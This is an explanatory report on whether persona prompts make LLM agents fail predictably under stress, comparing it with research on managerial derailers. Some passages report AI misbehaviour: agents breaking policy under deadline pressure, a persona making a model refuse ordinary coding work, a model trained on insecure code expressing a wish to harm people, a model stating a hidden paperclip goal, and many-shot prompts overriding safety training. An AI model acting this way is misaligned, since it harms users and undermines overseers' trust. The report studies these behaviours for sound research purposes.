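# Do assigned personas give language model agents predictable failures under stress?

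## What an assigned persona is and what predicting its failures would require

A persona prompt is text that tells a large language model what character, role or traits to adopt. It can be one line or several pages long, and developers usually put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user message. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,309 system prompts, over 90% of which contained role or identity instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, gives the example "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python" and says that even a single sentence makes a difference.

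How a persona changes an agent's behavior is less clear, especially when the work goes badly. Psychologists who study managers use the term "derailers" for strengths that become liabilities under stress, and they score them with a questionnaire called the Hogan Development Survey. If personas worked the same way in language model agents, a developer could predict an agent's failure by reading its prompt.

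### From a line of text to behaviour

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its input and output. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's software library for running models, shows how a persona enters that sequence. In its example, the system message describes a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a person can eat in one sitting. A template joins the two messages into one string, marks where each begins, and adds a marker that opens the assistant's reply. The model continues the string by explaining in pirate dialect that helicopters are not food. So a persona is text near the top of the sequence, and it affects the output the way other text does.

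Developers train models to give that text extra weight. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a hierarchy in which system prompts take precedence over user messages, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a "chain of command" for instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. This precedence is a trained tendency and can fail. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) describes a persona as a "soft instruction" that competes with the model's default disposition to help.

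*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model without an assigned persona still plays a character, the Assistant, which developers refine during the later stages of training. If this is right, experiments that use a "no persona" condition as their baseline are comparing one character with another, and some of what looks like a persona's effect comes from removing the Assistant's habits.

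Developers can also give a model a role by training it on examples, or by adding a direction to its internal activations while it generates text. A prompt needs neither training data nor access to the model's internals, but Sampedro Mazon and colleagues note that nobody can infer its effect from the wording alone.

### Traits, roles and demographic labels

Trait personas describe dispositions, as in this line from *The Personality Illusion* (2025): "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." Many such prompts draw on the Big Five, the standard set of broad personality traits in psychology: openness (curiosity and interest in new ideas), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and assertiveness), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and other negative emotions). *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM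 Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (Borchers, Tajik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes personality, a stable set of dispositions, from a persona, a role or style that a prompt induces. Trait personas use the vocabulary of personality, but whether they are also stable needs to be tested.

Role personas name a job or a field of expertise. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), for example, gave nine models prompts such as "You are an expert in biology". Demographic personas name a social group. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), a review of 47 papers that simulate personas, quotes a prompt that begins "You are a White individual with a Female gender identity". The review found that researchers word such prompts in substantially different ways, so two experiments on "the same" persona may have used quite different text.

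Real prompts mix these types. "You are a cautious analyst", for example, combines a trait with a role. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2026) classifies professions such as doctor and farmer as demographics, but this report treats them as roles. Explicit directives such as "always read before talking", which *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) separates from personality descriptions, fall outside all of these types. A trait persona makes behaviour harder to predict than a directive does because it doesn't name the action. The action depends on how the model interprets a trait such as thoroughness or boldness.

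### Agents, stressors and failure modes

An agent is a language model that acts over several steps, using tools or making choices with consequences. It may act on its own mistake at the next step, without a person having to act on it first as with a chatbot.

The persona has to last across those steps, and designs handle this differently. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), a study of paired agents, used the persona statement as the system prompt on every call and put the instructions, a table of earlier rounds and the current question below it in the user prompt. Cao and colleagues instead placed the persona in a short exchange before the task began. The choice may matter on long tasks, since Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found that models expressed a prompted role less and less over conversations of 30 turns.

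A stressor is a feature of the situation that makes good performance harder. The term doesn't imply that the model feels stress. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) likewise locates "agentic pressure" in the agent's circumstances, not in any psychological state of the model. Three stressors matter here, and each has an ordinary workplace form.

- **Deadline.** A travel agent must get a client to a meeting on time. Company policy forbids flights, and only a flight would arrive in time. Jiang and Tang built scenarios of this kind.
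- **Conflict.** An agent that reviews a company's accounts produces an estimate, and the client asks for a lower one, or somebody inside the audit firm challenges the figure. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) tested both.
- **Ambiguity.** A programmer asks a coding agent, "can you suggest some changes". The programmer may want a list of ideas or may want the agent to edit the file, and Anthropic warns that its models will sometimes only make suggestions when the user meant the edits.

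A failure mode is a recurring kind of failure, such as breaking a rule, giving in, refusing or over-checking. Whether an act is a failure depends on the task. In the travel case no valid plan exists, so a reasoned refusal is the correct result and booking the flight is the failure. If a train had been available, the same refusal would have been a failure. Counting all refusals as failures, or none, will therefore give an inaccurate picture of how a cautious persona performs.

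### Four claims that sound like one

"Personas change how agents fail under stress" runs together four claims that need different evidence.

The simplest claim is that the agent fails more or less often with the persona than without it. Cao and colleagues found large shifts of this kind. The model DeepSeek-V3 scored 71.2 on a card game without a persona and 45.0 under a persona from Africa. On simulated household tasks, the same persona raised its success rate from 86% to 90%. So even this claim means little unless it specifies the task. Testing it also requires a second control besides the model without a persona, because any added sentence may change the output. Luz de Araujo and colleagues told models that their name was Gustavo or that their favourite colour was green, and irrelevant details like these significantly changed accuracy in between 14% and 59% of tasks, depending on the model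 and the detail. Their measure takes the worst result among twelve names or six colours, which inflates the count somewhat, but drops of almost 30 percentage points are hard to explain that way. An experiment that compares a "thorough" agent only with one that has no persona cannot separate the effect of thoroughness from the effect of adding a persona sentence.

The kind of failure can also change while the failure rate stays the same. Suppose two agents each fail 20 tasks in 100. One breaks a rule in 15 of them and over-checks in five; the other does the reverse. They have the same score but different failure signatures, meaning the mix of failure modes typical of each agent, and the difference would matter to a bank choosing between them. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in paired role-play conversations based on users' logs.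 Personas deepened the expert content and improved adherence to procedure, but weakened strict instruction following and increased unsupported specifics about the real world.

Neither finding involves stress. To say that stress enlarges a persona's effect is to claim an interaction, in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Testing this takes at least four conditions: with and without the persona, each with and without the stressor. A second factor can also shrink a persona's effect. Borchers and colleagues had agents with different personas agree on labels for tutoring transcripts, and mixed personas delayed agreement in four of six models. Raising the temperature, which makes output more random, reduced the delay in three of those four. Temperature is not a stressor, but this is the same kind of interaction.

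The last claim is that the change matches what the description would lead a reader to expect. Luz de Araujo and colleagues call this fidelity. To measure it, they write down the expected order of a set of personas, for instance from uneducated to graduate level, rank the same personas by measured accuracy, and compute Kendall's rank correlation between the two orders. A value of 1 means full agreement and −1 a complete reversal. Behaviour can also change in the opposite direction from the one expected. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), which tests models on positions from the board game Ludo, Anthropic's Haiku captured an opponent's piece in 66% of the relevant positions under neutral instructions and in 88% when the prompt told it to play safely. Asking the model about itself can't establish whether its behaviour matches the description, because *The Personality Illusion* found that models' self-reports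 diverge from their behaviour.

Researchers have to write down which failures they expect from a persona under stress before they run the experiment. If they choose an explanation after seeing the data, they will always find that the persona fits. For example, they could expect a "thorough" agent to over-check its work and miss deadlines, or just as easily expect it to break fewer rules.

Prediction requires all four, and the pattern must also hold on tasks and models that were not used to find it. Wang and colleagues offer a direct test across tasks, which is to train a classifier to recognise ten personas from an agent's behaviour in one game, then see whether it can identify them from behaviour in another, where guessing would be right one time in ten. For models, the practical problem is that they are replaced often. Anthropic lists sixteen current Claude models in its guide and tells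 developers to re-check a technique measured on one model before applying it to another. Much of the published evidence on personas comes from models several generations older than these.

### An invented example

The numbers below are made up. An agent works through a set of tasks, first with ample time and then under a deadline, and an observer records how often it fails.

| Condition | Ample time | Deadline | Rise in points | Failure rate multiplied by | Odds multiplied by |
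|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 10% | 20% | 10 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Persona A | 10% | 35% | 25 | 3.5 | 4.85 |
| Persona B | 20% | 36% | 16 | 1.8 | 2.25 |

The deadline raises the failure rate by 10 percentage points without a persona and by 25 with persona A, so the interaction is (35 − 10) − (20 − 10) = 15 percentage points. With ample time, the failure rate is 10% with or without the persona, so a developer who tested only in that condition would miss the effect.

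Whether persona B changes the deadline's effect depends on how that effect is measured. The deadline adds 16 points with persona B and 10 without a persona, an apparent interaction of 6 points. But statisticians often analyse failure rates as odds, the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing. Without a persona, the deadline raises the odds from 10/90 to 20/80, or from 0.111 to 0.25, a factor of 2.25. With persona B, it raises them from 20/80 to 36/64, or from 0.25 to 0.5625, the same factor. On this scale there is no interaction, because the persona and the deadline each raise the odds of failure without altering the other's effect. If one instead divides the later failure rate by the earlier one, persona B appears to weaken the deadline's effect, from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.8.

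All of these calculations are valid. Percentage points matter to someone who pays for failed tasks, because persona B produces six more failures per hundred tasks than the two separate effects would add up to. It is harder to tell whether the persona changes the agent's response to pressure, because the answer depends on the scale. Persona A avoids this problem because the agent fails 10% of the time in calm conditions with or without it. Any scale on which a higher failure rate counts as more will therefore show that the deadline had a larger effect with the persona. This makes experiments easiest to interpret when the persona makes no difference in calm conditions.

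Detecting an interaction also takes many runs, because the estimate combines the noise of four measurements. With 100 independent runs in each condition, the standard error of persona A's 15-point interaction is about 7.5 points, so the interaction is only two standard errors from zero. Wang and colleagues, who had a different purpose, ran each persona 21 times in each game on each model. With 21 runs per condition, the standard error would be about 16 points, which is larger than the interaction itself. Persona B's 6-point interaction would need roughly 700 runs per condition to be two standard errors from zero.

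### Three views

There are three readings of the evidence. The first extends Marks and colleagues' account of models as simulators of characters, and holds that an assigned persona brings its character's typical weaknesses along with the strengths the developer wanted. The second, which draws on the games of Wang and colleagues, is that the task determines what an agent does and the persona mostly changes how it talks. The third is that persona effects are real but specific to particular models. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, for example, the persona stopped Anthropic's Opus from writing code in a fifth of cases but had effectively no effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

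## How research on managers ties personality to failure

Psychologists have studied whether managers' weaknesses come along with their strengths since the 1960s. Jon Bentz spent thirty years studying failed managers at the American retailer Sears, Roebuck and Company. According to a review of the field by Conger (2024), *Leveraging Leadership Development to Pre-Empt Leader Derailments*, these managers were bright and socially skilled, but some failed because they couldn't delegate or build a team, and others because they let emotion cloud their judgement. Bentz's list of causes also included "an overriding personality defect".

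### From interviews to a questionnaire

In the 1980s the Center for Creative Leadership, a nonprofit in North Carolina that studies and trains leaders, studied this kind of failure and called it derailment. In *Preventing Derailment*, Lombardo and Eichinger (1989) use the word only for managers who wanted to keep rising, and whose employers expected them to, until the employer demoted them, fired them or stopped promoting them. They estimate that perhaps 30–50% of high-potential managers and executives derail, though the upper figure comes from only two companies.

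The center's first study, which Morgan McCall and Michael Lombardo published in 1983, drew 20 cases of success and 20 of derailment from interviews with senior executives at three US industrial companies. According to the summary in *A Look at Derailment Today* (Leslie and Van Velsor, 1996), both groups had succeeded early on. The executives who reached the top had done more varied kinds of work, kept their composure under stress and got along with all sorts of people. Those who derailed were often technical geniuses or tenacious problem-solvers, and some of their strengths became weaknesses when the job changed.

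Lombardo and Eichinger trace several such careers stage by stage. A manager who likes to work alone does well as long as the job rewards individual problem-solving. Nobody notices that this manager has never learned to delegate or to settle a conflict between subordinates. Then a promotion makes building a team the main task, and the manager can't do it. When a job was too big for them, successful executives learned to develop their subordinates, while those who later derailed looked to the boss for help, introduced more systems of control and worked longer hours.

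In the 1990s Leslie and Van Velsor repeated the exercise with 20 senior executives in the United States and 42 in Europe. Each described one manager who had reached the top and one who had been expected to but hadn't. Two explanations came up in at least half of the derailment cases on both continents: poor working relations (50% in the US and 64% in Europe) and an inability to develop or adapt (60% and 62%).

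These interviews can't show that anyone could have predicted the failures, because the executives already knew how each career had ended, and many had taken part in the decisions that ended it. Leslie and Van Velsor acknowledge this problem and give ambition as an example. Interviewees listed ambition as a reason for success and being "too ambitious" as a reason for derailment, and they may have added the "too" only after the manager failed.

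A questionnaire can avoid this because people can answer it before anyone knows how they will perform. In 1997 the psychologists Robert and Joyce Hogan published one called the Hogan Development Survey (HDS), which their company, Hogan Assessments, sells. *Assessing leadership* (Hogan and Hogan, 2001) reviewed the literature on derailment, proposed a taxonomy of the factors behind it and described the HDS as a way to measure them. The Hogans wanted to measure the dispositions behind failing managers' behaviour, while the Center for Creative Leadership had mostly catalogued the behaviour itself.

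### The eleven scales

The HDS has 154 items, fourteen for each of its eleven scales, and people rate how much they agree with each item. *Normal and Derailing Personality Predictors of Counterproductive Work Behaviors* (Boudreaux, Muller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the scales into three groups derived from the work of the psychoanalyst Karen Horney. People who move away from others manage feelings of inadequacy by avoiding connection. Those who move against others manage self-doubt through dominance and intimidation, and those who move toward others build alliances to reduce the threat of criticism.

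| Group | Scale | What a high scorer tends to be like |
|---|---|---|
| Away from people | Excitable | Moody, and reactive under pressure |
| | Skeptical | Distrustful of other people's motives |
| | Cautious | Hesitant to take risks |
| | Reserved | Detached and socially withdrawn |
| | Leisurely | Cooperative on the surface, privately resistant |
| Against people | Bold | Overconfident, with a sense of entitlement |
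| | Mischievous | Impulsive, and inclined to test limits |
| | Colorful | Dramatic and attention-seeking |
| | Imaginative | Creative to the point of being impractical |
| Toward people | Diligent | Perfectionistic and overly meticulous |
| | Dutiful | Eager to please and slow to contradict a superior |

Conger calls these tendencies personality disorders because the Hogans modeled them on the psychiatric manual's categories. Boudreaux and colleagues describe them as falling below clinical thresholds, so a high score is not a diagnosis.

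The "against" scales are more closely related than the "toward" scales. In Boudreaux and colleagues' data, the four "against" scales correlate with one another at between .55 and .67 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so somebody who scores high on one will probably score high on the others. The two "toward" scales, Diligent and Dutiful, correlate at only .17, so perfectionists and people-pleasers are mostly different people, though they may share a motive.

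Several scales also overlap heavily with ordinary personality traits. Excitable correlates at −.83 with Adjustment, a scale for emotional stability on the same publisher's general questionnaire, and Cautious correlates at −.84 with Ambition. If somebody's Excitable score predicts an outburst, that may be mostly because it measures emotional instability. To show that derailers predict anything beyond what ordinary traits do, a study has to measure both.

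### How a strength becomes a failure

A hypothetical finance manager who scores high on Diligent checks every figure. This is useful at first, because the reports contain few errors and senior managers notice. In the Hogans' account, derailers begin as helpful tendencies like this one, which explains why they are hard to spot in an interview and why companies promote the people who have them.

The manager then starts to overuse this strength, checking figures that don't need checking, then the work of people who are better at it. Similarly, according to Hogan Assessments' *The Dark Side of Leadership*, excessive charm can look like manipulation, and excessive creativity like impracticality. Success makes the excess harder to correct because, as Conger notes, promotions and good reviews encourage overconfidence and make people less receptive to criticism.

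Most people keep such habits in check by watching how others react. The finance manager, for example, sees that a subordinate is annoyed and lets a report go through. In the Hogans' account, this self-monitoring takes effort and weakens under load. Hogan Assessments' *The Dark Side of Personality* says that the longer people are under pressure, the less able they are to manage their behaviour. The company says boredom can also make self-monitoring lapse, and Conger cites an argument that high status has a similar effect, because senior people have more freedom to act as they like.

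The last step is the damage, which other people notice before the manager does. Subordinates conclude that the manager doesn't trust them, stop bringing problems forward and perhaps ask for a transfer. In Hogan Assessments' *Six Lessons on Leadership from Bob Hogan*, Robert Hogan argues that the different derailers all erode employees' trust, raise their stress and worsen their performance. Poor relationships also leave the manager more vulnerable to later mistakes. People forgive a manager they get on with, but they may stop supporting one they don't get on with after an ordinary error.

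The Hogans' account differs from what the Center for Creative Leadership found, though writers often treat the two as the same. In the center's cases, a manager can behave as before but move into a job that calls for different behaviour. Independence, for example, is good in an engineer but bad in the head of a department, even when nobody is under stress. The Hogans describe managers whose behaviour becomes more extreme because they have stopped holding it back, which can happen without any change of job. Testing the center's explanation requires following people through promotions, while testing the Hogans' requires observing the same people when they are relaxed and when they are under strain. A study with one questionnaire and one round of ratings can support the claim that personality matters, but it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

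### Misconduct that workers reported themselves

Boudreaux and colleagues recruited 762 adults through two online platforms and kept 704 after removing people without jobs and careless respondents. These were workers in general, not managers. They completed the HDS and the general personality questionnaire a week or two apart. About six months later, they reported how often they had committed eleven kinds of misconduct: theft, destruction of property, misuse of information, misuse of time and resources, unsafe behaviour, poor attendance, poor-quality work, alcohol use, drug use, inappropriate verbal acts, and inappropriate physical acts.

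Because the scales overlap, the researchers used a method that divides the explained variance among correlated predictors. Colorful, Mischievous and Leisurely were the strongest predictors among the HDS scales. Colorful was the top predictor of theft, destruction of property and physical aggression. Mischievous was the top predictor of unsafe behaviour, and Leisurely of misuse of information and poor attendance. The ordinary traits predicted some other behaviours better, and low emotional stability was by far the best predictor of poor-quality work.

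Together, the eighteen scales in the two questionnaires explained only 8% to 16% of the variance, depending on the kind of misconduct. The HDS scales contributed 4 to 9 percentage points of that. Colorful accounted for about a quarter of what the scales explained about destruction of property, or roughly 2% of the variance. Some of the total is due to chance, since eighteen scales unrelated to the outcome would explain 2% to 3% in a sample of this size. Even without correcting for chance, the highest figure, 16%, corresponds to a correlation of .40. If the scores were normally distributed, a worker predicted to be in the worse half for misconduct would be there about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

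Three problems make the figures less trustworthy. The same people supplied both the personality scores and the reports of misconduct, so a person who is frank about breaking rules may look worse on both. The misconduct questionnaire set no time frame, so some of the acts may have happened before the personality test that is supposed to predict them. Because almost nobody reported physical aggression (the average score was 7.1 on a scale from 7 to 35), the finding about Colorful and aggression depends on a handful of people.

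Research from outside the company supports the general link between unpleasant traits and misconduct. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 independent samples totalling 43,907 people. The Dark Triad consists of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Boudreaux and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as estimating that the three traits explain about 28% of the variance in misconduct. That figure isn't directly comparable with their own, because O'Boyle and colleagues corrected the underlying correlations upwards for measurement error.

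But the Dark Triad has no counterpart to Diligent or Dutiful, and measures of misconduct don't capture the harm those traits do. In Boudreaux and colleagues' data, people with high Diligent scores reported slightly less theft and slightly less wasted time (correlations of −.12 and −.11). A perfectionist who reviews every subordinate's work three times isn't committing misconduct, so somebody has to ask the subordinates to find that failure.

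### Ratings by other people

In *The dark side of personality and extreme leader behavior*, Kaiser, LeBreton and Hogan (2015) had 4,906 co-workers rate 320 American and European managers and executives, about fifteen raters for each. Co-workers could say that a manager did too little or too much of each of four leadership behaviours. A test of overuse needs this option, because most rating forms treat more of a good behaviour as better. They found most of the links they had predicted between these ratings and scores on the Hogan Development Survey (HDS), and they describe the overall effects as medium-sized.

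Managers with scores near the average on the derailer scales came closest to the right amount of each behaviour. High scorers went to extremes, as the overuse account predicts. Low scorers did too, which was unexpected because a low score should be harmless if derailers are simply strengths in excess. A slide presentation on the HDS hosted by SHRM, a professional association for human resources, also describes problems at both ends: "Too much dark side will get you fired; not enough will get you ignored." Conger suggests why low scores can be a problem. Somebody with very little boldness may be indecisive, and somebody with very little imagination may lack vision.

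In an earlier study, Kaiser and Hogan's (2011) *Personality, leader behavior, and overdoing it*, managers began to overdo leadership behaviours at personality scores less extreme than the researchers had predicted. The average multiple correlation between personality and behaviour was .51, or about 26% of the variance, well above anything in the misconduct study. This may be partly because raters were asked about specific behaviours and could report an excess of them.

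Benson's (2006) doctoral thesis, *New Explorations in the Field of Leadership Research*, tested whether leadership performance follows an inverted U, rising with a dark-side trait up to a point and then falling. It used three samples of 1,306, 290 and 220 people. The two smaller samples took the HDS, and the largest took another publisher's inventory. The results partly supported the inverted U. After controlling for the Big Five traits, which overlap with the dark-side scales, dark-side measures explained an additional 2% to 5% of the variance in leadership performance across the samples, a small but real contribution.

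The link between "dark" traits and failure is less consistent over longer periods. Harms, Spain and Hannah (2011), in *Leader development and the dark side of personality*, followed more than 900 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, for three years, using outside ratings of how they developed as leaders. Adding the dark traits to the statistical models significantly improved their fit, but cadets who scored higher on some of those traits developed better. This fits the Center for Creative Leadership's view that how much harm a trait does depends on what the setting demands. It also suggests that a high score is not a warning in itself.

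Gaddis and Foster (2015), in *Meta-Analysis of Dark Side Personality Characteristics and Critical Work Behaviors among Leaders*, addressed that dependence by examining job demands separately. They first used a worldwide archive of job analyses to identify the behaviours that matter most in managerial work. For each behaviour, they then combined the results of studies that had both dark-side scores and performance ratings for it. This design can detect effects that a single rating of overall performance can miss because a trait helps with one part of the job and hurts another.

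The most recent study, Dilweg's *Convergence of Hogan Derailment Risk and Multisource Leadership Feedback* (2026), compared the HDS scores of 146 US Navy submarine officers, whose work is likely to be stressful, with written comments from their peers and subordinates. The research team coded the comments for five themes, each the expected sign of one HDS scale: emotional reactivity for Excitable, withdrawal for Reserved, risk aversion for Cautious, passive resistance for Leisurely and overcontrol for Diligent.

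Two of the five scales, Excitable and Diligent, predicted the behavior their descriptions suggest, with odds ratios of 2.46 and 1.74. Reserved predicted passive resistance, which Leisurely was supposed to predict, instead of withdrawal. Leisurely and Cautious predicted nothing, although 28.8% of the officers scored in the high-risk range on each.

Even those two results are weaker than they look. Dilweg's slides describe the odds ratio of 2.46 as "2.5x more likely", but three quarters of all the officers received at least one comment about emotional reactivity, and when a theme is that common, the odds ratio overstates the difference in likelihood. If each officer counts once, the ratio implies that about 86% of the high scorers received such a comment, against 72% of the others. For the pairing of Diligent and overcontrol, the figures would be about 88% and 81%. With 146 officers, neither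 gap would normally be statistically significant, though Dilweg reports both as significant, without confidence intervals. The analysis may have counted individual comments instead, but several comments about one officer are not independent evidence. Dilweg also had 25 pairings of scale and theme to test, so about one should reach significance by chance.

### Who did the research, and whether anyone measured stress

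Three of the misconduct study's four authors work for Hogan Assessments, and the paper declares no conflict of interest. Joyce Hogan, who co-wrote the HDS, co-wrote both studies of overdone behaviour. Benson thanks the company for data and names Jeff Foster, an author of the 2015 meta-analysis, as one of the people there who helped. Harms works at a university, but *20 Years on the Dark Side* announces a later article that Harms wrote with Robert Hogan and Kaiser. The Navy study is the only one that certainly used the HDS and came from a team with no evident tie to the company, and its results are the weakest of the studies that certainly used the HDS.

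This means outsiders have had few chances to check the findings. Boudreaux and colleagues published their code and processed data but not the raw data, which are proprietary, and they did not register their hypotheses in advance. The findings may still be right, and several are inconvenient for a company that sells the test, such as the finding that low scorers also went to extremes.

A larger gap is that none of these studies compared derailer scores with a measure of how much stress each person was under, though nearly every description of the HDS mentions stress. Boudreaux and colleagues leave job stress to future research. Dilweg infers it from the setting, and the slides describe the officers' reactions as occurring "under stress" because submarines are cramped and deployments are long. But every officer served in that setting, and without a calmer setting to compare it with, nobody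 can tell whether the Excitable officers would have behaved differently ashore. The evidence so far therefore connects derailer scores to bad conduct in general, but doesn't show whether stress brings that conduct out.

The nearest substitute for a measure of stress is emotional stability. Kaiser and colleagues found that dark-side traits were more strongly linked to excessive behaviour in managers with low emotional stability, and Benson found partial support for a similar pattern. This is an interaction between two traits rather than between a trait and stress. Managers with low emotional stability may meet more stress than others, react more strongly to the same amount, or also overdo things when they aren't under stress, and a questionnaire filled in once can't distinguish these possibilities.

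## The view that a persona brings its character's weaknesses with it

Derailer researchers assume that traits come in bundles, so an employer who wants diligence may also get overcontrol. A language model has no upbringing or career that could have produced such a bundle, but it learned from text in which people's strengths and weaknesses appear together. According to the first of the three views, this is enough for a persona prompt to give the model weaknesses that the prompt doesn't mention.

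### How a model could learn a character's failures

Developers first train a language model to predict how documents continue. Marks and colleagues argue that it can't do this well without representing the people in those documents. One of their examples is a story completed by a Claude model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Linda wants David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job. David has been pursuing the same job for months, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write a plausible story like this, a model needs some representation of what David wants and of how an ambitious person behaves when a friend's request conflicts with their own goals.

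*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on shaping a model's values from the start of training, defines a persona as whatever stays constant across one speaker's documents. A person may write formally at work and casually to friends, but how they respond to each situation stays constant, so "persona and situation together predict behavior". On this definition, a persona includes how someone acts when a deadline is close, and a model that has learned the persona has also learned that behavior.

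Marks and colleagues describe the result of this first stage as a probability distribution over characters. Later training shifts the distribution toward a helpful Assistant, with each training example serving as evidence of what the Assistant is like. The result is still a distribution, and they hold that whatever the model reads while it is running shifts it further. They use this to explain why a prompt with a great many examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests can break safety training. The examples give the model overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

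A persona prompt would work in the same way. The chance of a failure is then a weighted average over characters:

P(failure | prompt, situation) = Σ P(character | prompt) × P(failure | character, situation)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training text contains two kinds of analyst. Perfectionists miss 60% of tight deadlines and other analysts miss 10%, but both miss only 5% when they have ample time. Without a persona, the model gives perfectionists a weight of 5%, and adding the word "thorough" raises this to 30%. The failure rate under a tight deadline rises from 12.5% to 25%, while the rate with ample time stays at 5%. The developer asked only for thoroughness, and the extra failures appear only under pressure, which is the pattern described in derailer research.

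This explanation could be wrong in several ways. The word "thorough" may barely change how much weight the model gives to each character it could play, or later training may have tied the model so closely to the Assistant character that one line of prompt makes little difference. The training text may also not link thoroughness with a perfectionist's weaknesses, or may caricature the link, since a model learns how people write about perfectionists rather than how they behave.

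Research on models' internals supports part of the account. Anthropic's *persona vectors* describes patterns of activity in a model's neural network that control its character traits. According to Marks and colleagues, it found patterns for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and system prompts could strengthen or weaken them. A model that normally behaves well may still be able to produce other characters' failures. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), which tries to make chosen personas hard to elicit, starts from the observation that a trait may be nearly absent under the default prompt and strong when a prompt asks for it.

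The account doesn't cover every kind of failure. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry", mistakes that few of the people in their training text would make. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the limits of the model simulating the character, much as a novelist who is bad at chess can't write a grandmaster's games. The view therefore predicts an agent's likely choices, such as whether to cut a corner or give in to a client, better than it predicts such mistakes.

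### Traits that nobody asked for

The best evidence that models bundle traits comes from training experiments with strange side effects. In work that Marks and colleagues review, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and it also expressed a desire to harm people. Another model, trained to use archaic bird names, answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, saying that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of person would have produced the training examples. Someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious, and someone who uses obsolete bird names is more likely to be living in an earlier time.

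A few words can have a similar effect without any training. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Making paperclips is the standard example in stories about AI taking over the world, and Marks and colleagues consider it very unlikely that training had rewarded this goal. The model supplied the flaw that usually goes with the type of character the opening line implied.

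Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning tended to be worse when it did. A panicking character would behave this way, but the model may have expressed panic mostly in hard positions, where it would have played badly anyway.

A LessWrong reader of the essay by Marks and colleagues objected that its account could have explained the opposite results equally well. The reader argued that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better, so if the model trained on such code had stayed harmless, one could have said it had correctly inferred that the author was incompetent, not malicious. One co-author replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary accidents, because the security holes appear for no apparent reason, and that the opposite result would be very hard to explain in the case of the bird names. The reader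 conceded that the bird example was harder to dismiss but still thought surprising predictions made in advance would be worth much more than explanations made afterwards.

The reader's argument about base rates applies to persona prompts. Whether a "thorough analyst" persona should lead to missed deadlines depends on whether thorough analysts in the training text miss deadlines more often than other analysts do. A developer who guesses at this relies on a stereotype, which may differ from the one the model learned. The experiments that follow measure how models behave when given a persona.

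### Agents that had to wait for a marshmallow

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the Stanford marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered preschool children one treat immediately or a larger reward if they waited. The agent read in its prompt that it had one marshmallow and would get two if it waited 20 minutes. At each of 20 steps, it had to answer either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow", and eating ended the run.

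The researchers varied the persona's age (child, adult, senior or unstated) and its attitude to marshmallows (craving, liking, neutral or unstated). They also varied whether the agent was alone or could see what others had chosen, and whether it had to use a tool for questioning itself or was only given the option. They ran all 64 combinations on eight models, making 84,540 runs, or about 165 for each combination on each model. The models were mostly small or old, among them GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B.

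About one run in six ended with the agent eating early. To measure what the personas contributed, Bogdanov and colleagues used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until an event such as a relapse. They estimated the hazard h(t), the chance that an agent eats at step t if it hasn't eaten before, with a regression:

log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α(t) + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The term α(t) gives each step its own baseline, which matters because the risk varied widely over time. About 6% of agents ate in the first minute, and few did in most later minutes. Each x marks a condition, such as a child persona, and exponentiating its β gives an odds ratio. Compared with an adult persona, a child persona multiplied the odds of eating at any given step by 8.65 and a senior persona by 5.60. The table converts all the persona results to the same baseline, an agent without that kind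 of persona text.

| Persona text | Odds of eating at a given step, relative to no such text |
|---|---|
| Adult | 1.1 |
| Senior | 6.2 |
| Child | 9.6 |
| Neutral about marshmallows | 1.1 |
| Likes marshmallows | 1.9 |
| Craves marshmallows | 4.2 |

These are large effects. If adults had a constant 0.2% chance of eating at each step, 4% of them would eat within 20 steps, compared with 20% of seniors and 29% of children. The situation mattered much less than the persona. Letting agents see each other's choices left the odds almost unchanged (an odds ratio of 0.99), and compulsory self-questioning raised them slightly (1.10). When the researchers removed the personas, nearly every agent waited to the end, so in this task the personas caused most of the failures.

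The adult and neutral personas also serve as a control for added text. Both left the odds close to what they were without it, so the effects of the child, senior and craving personas come from their content.

It is harder to say whether the content worked in the way the view proposes. The four attitudes to marshmallows produced failures in the order their descriptions suggest, but telling a model that its character craves marshmallows is close to telling it to eat one. The child persona is a better test because it mentions no desire. However, the marshmallow test is one of the best-known experiments in psychology, and its subjects were children who often couldn't wait. A model trained on text from the internet has probably read about children in this situation many times. The mechanism is supposed to work through such associations, but the result doesn't show that it works for a character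 and a situation that seldom appear together.

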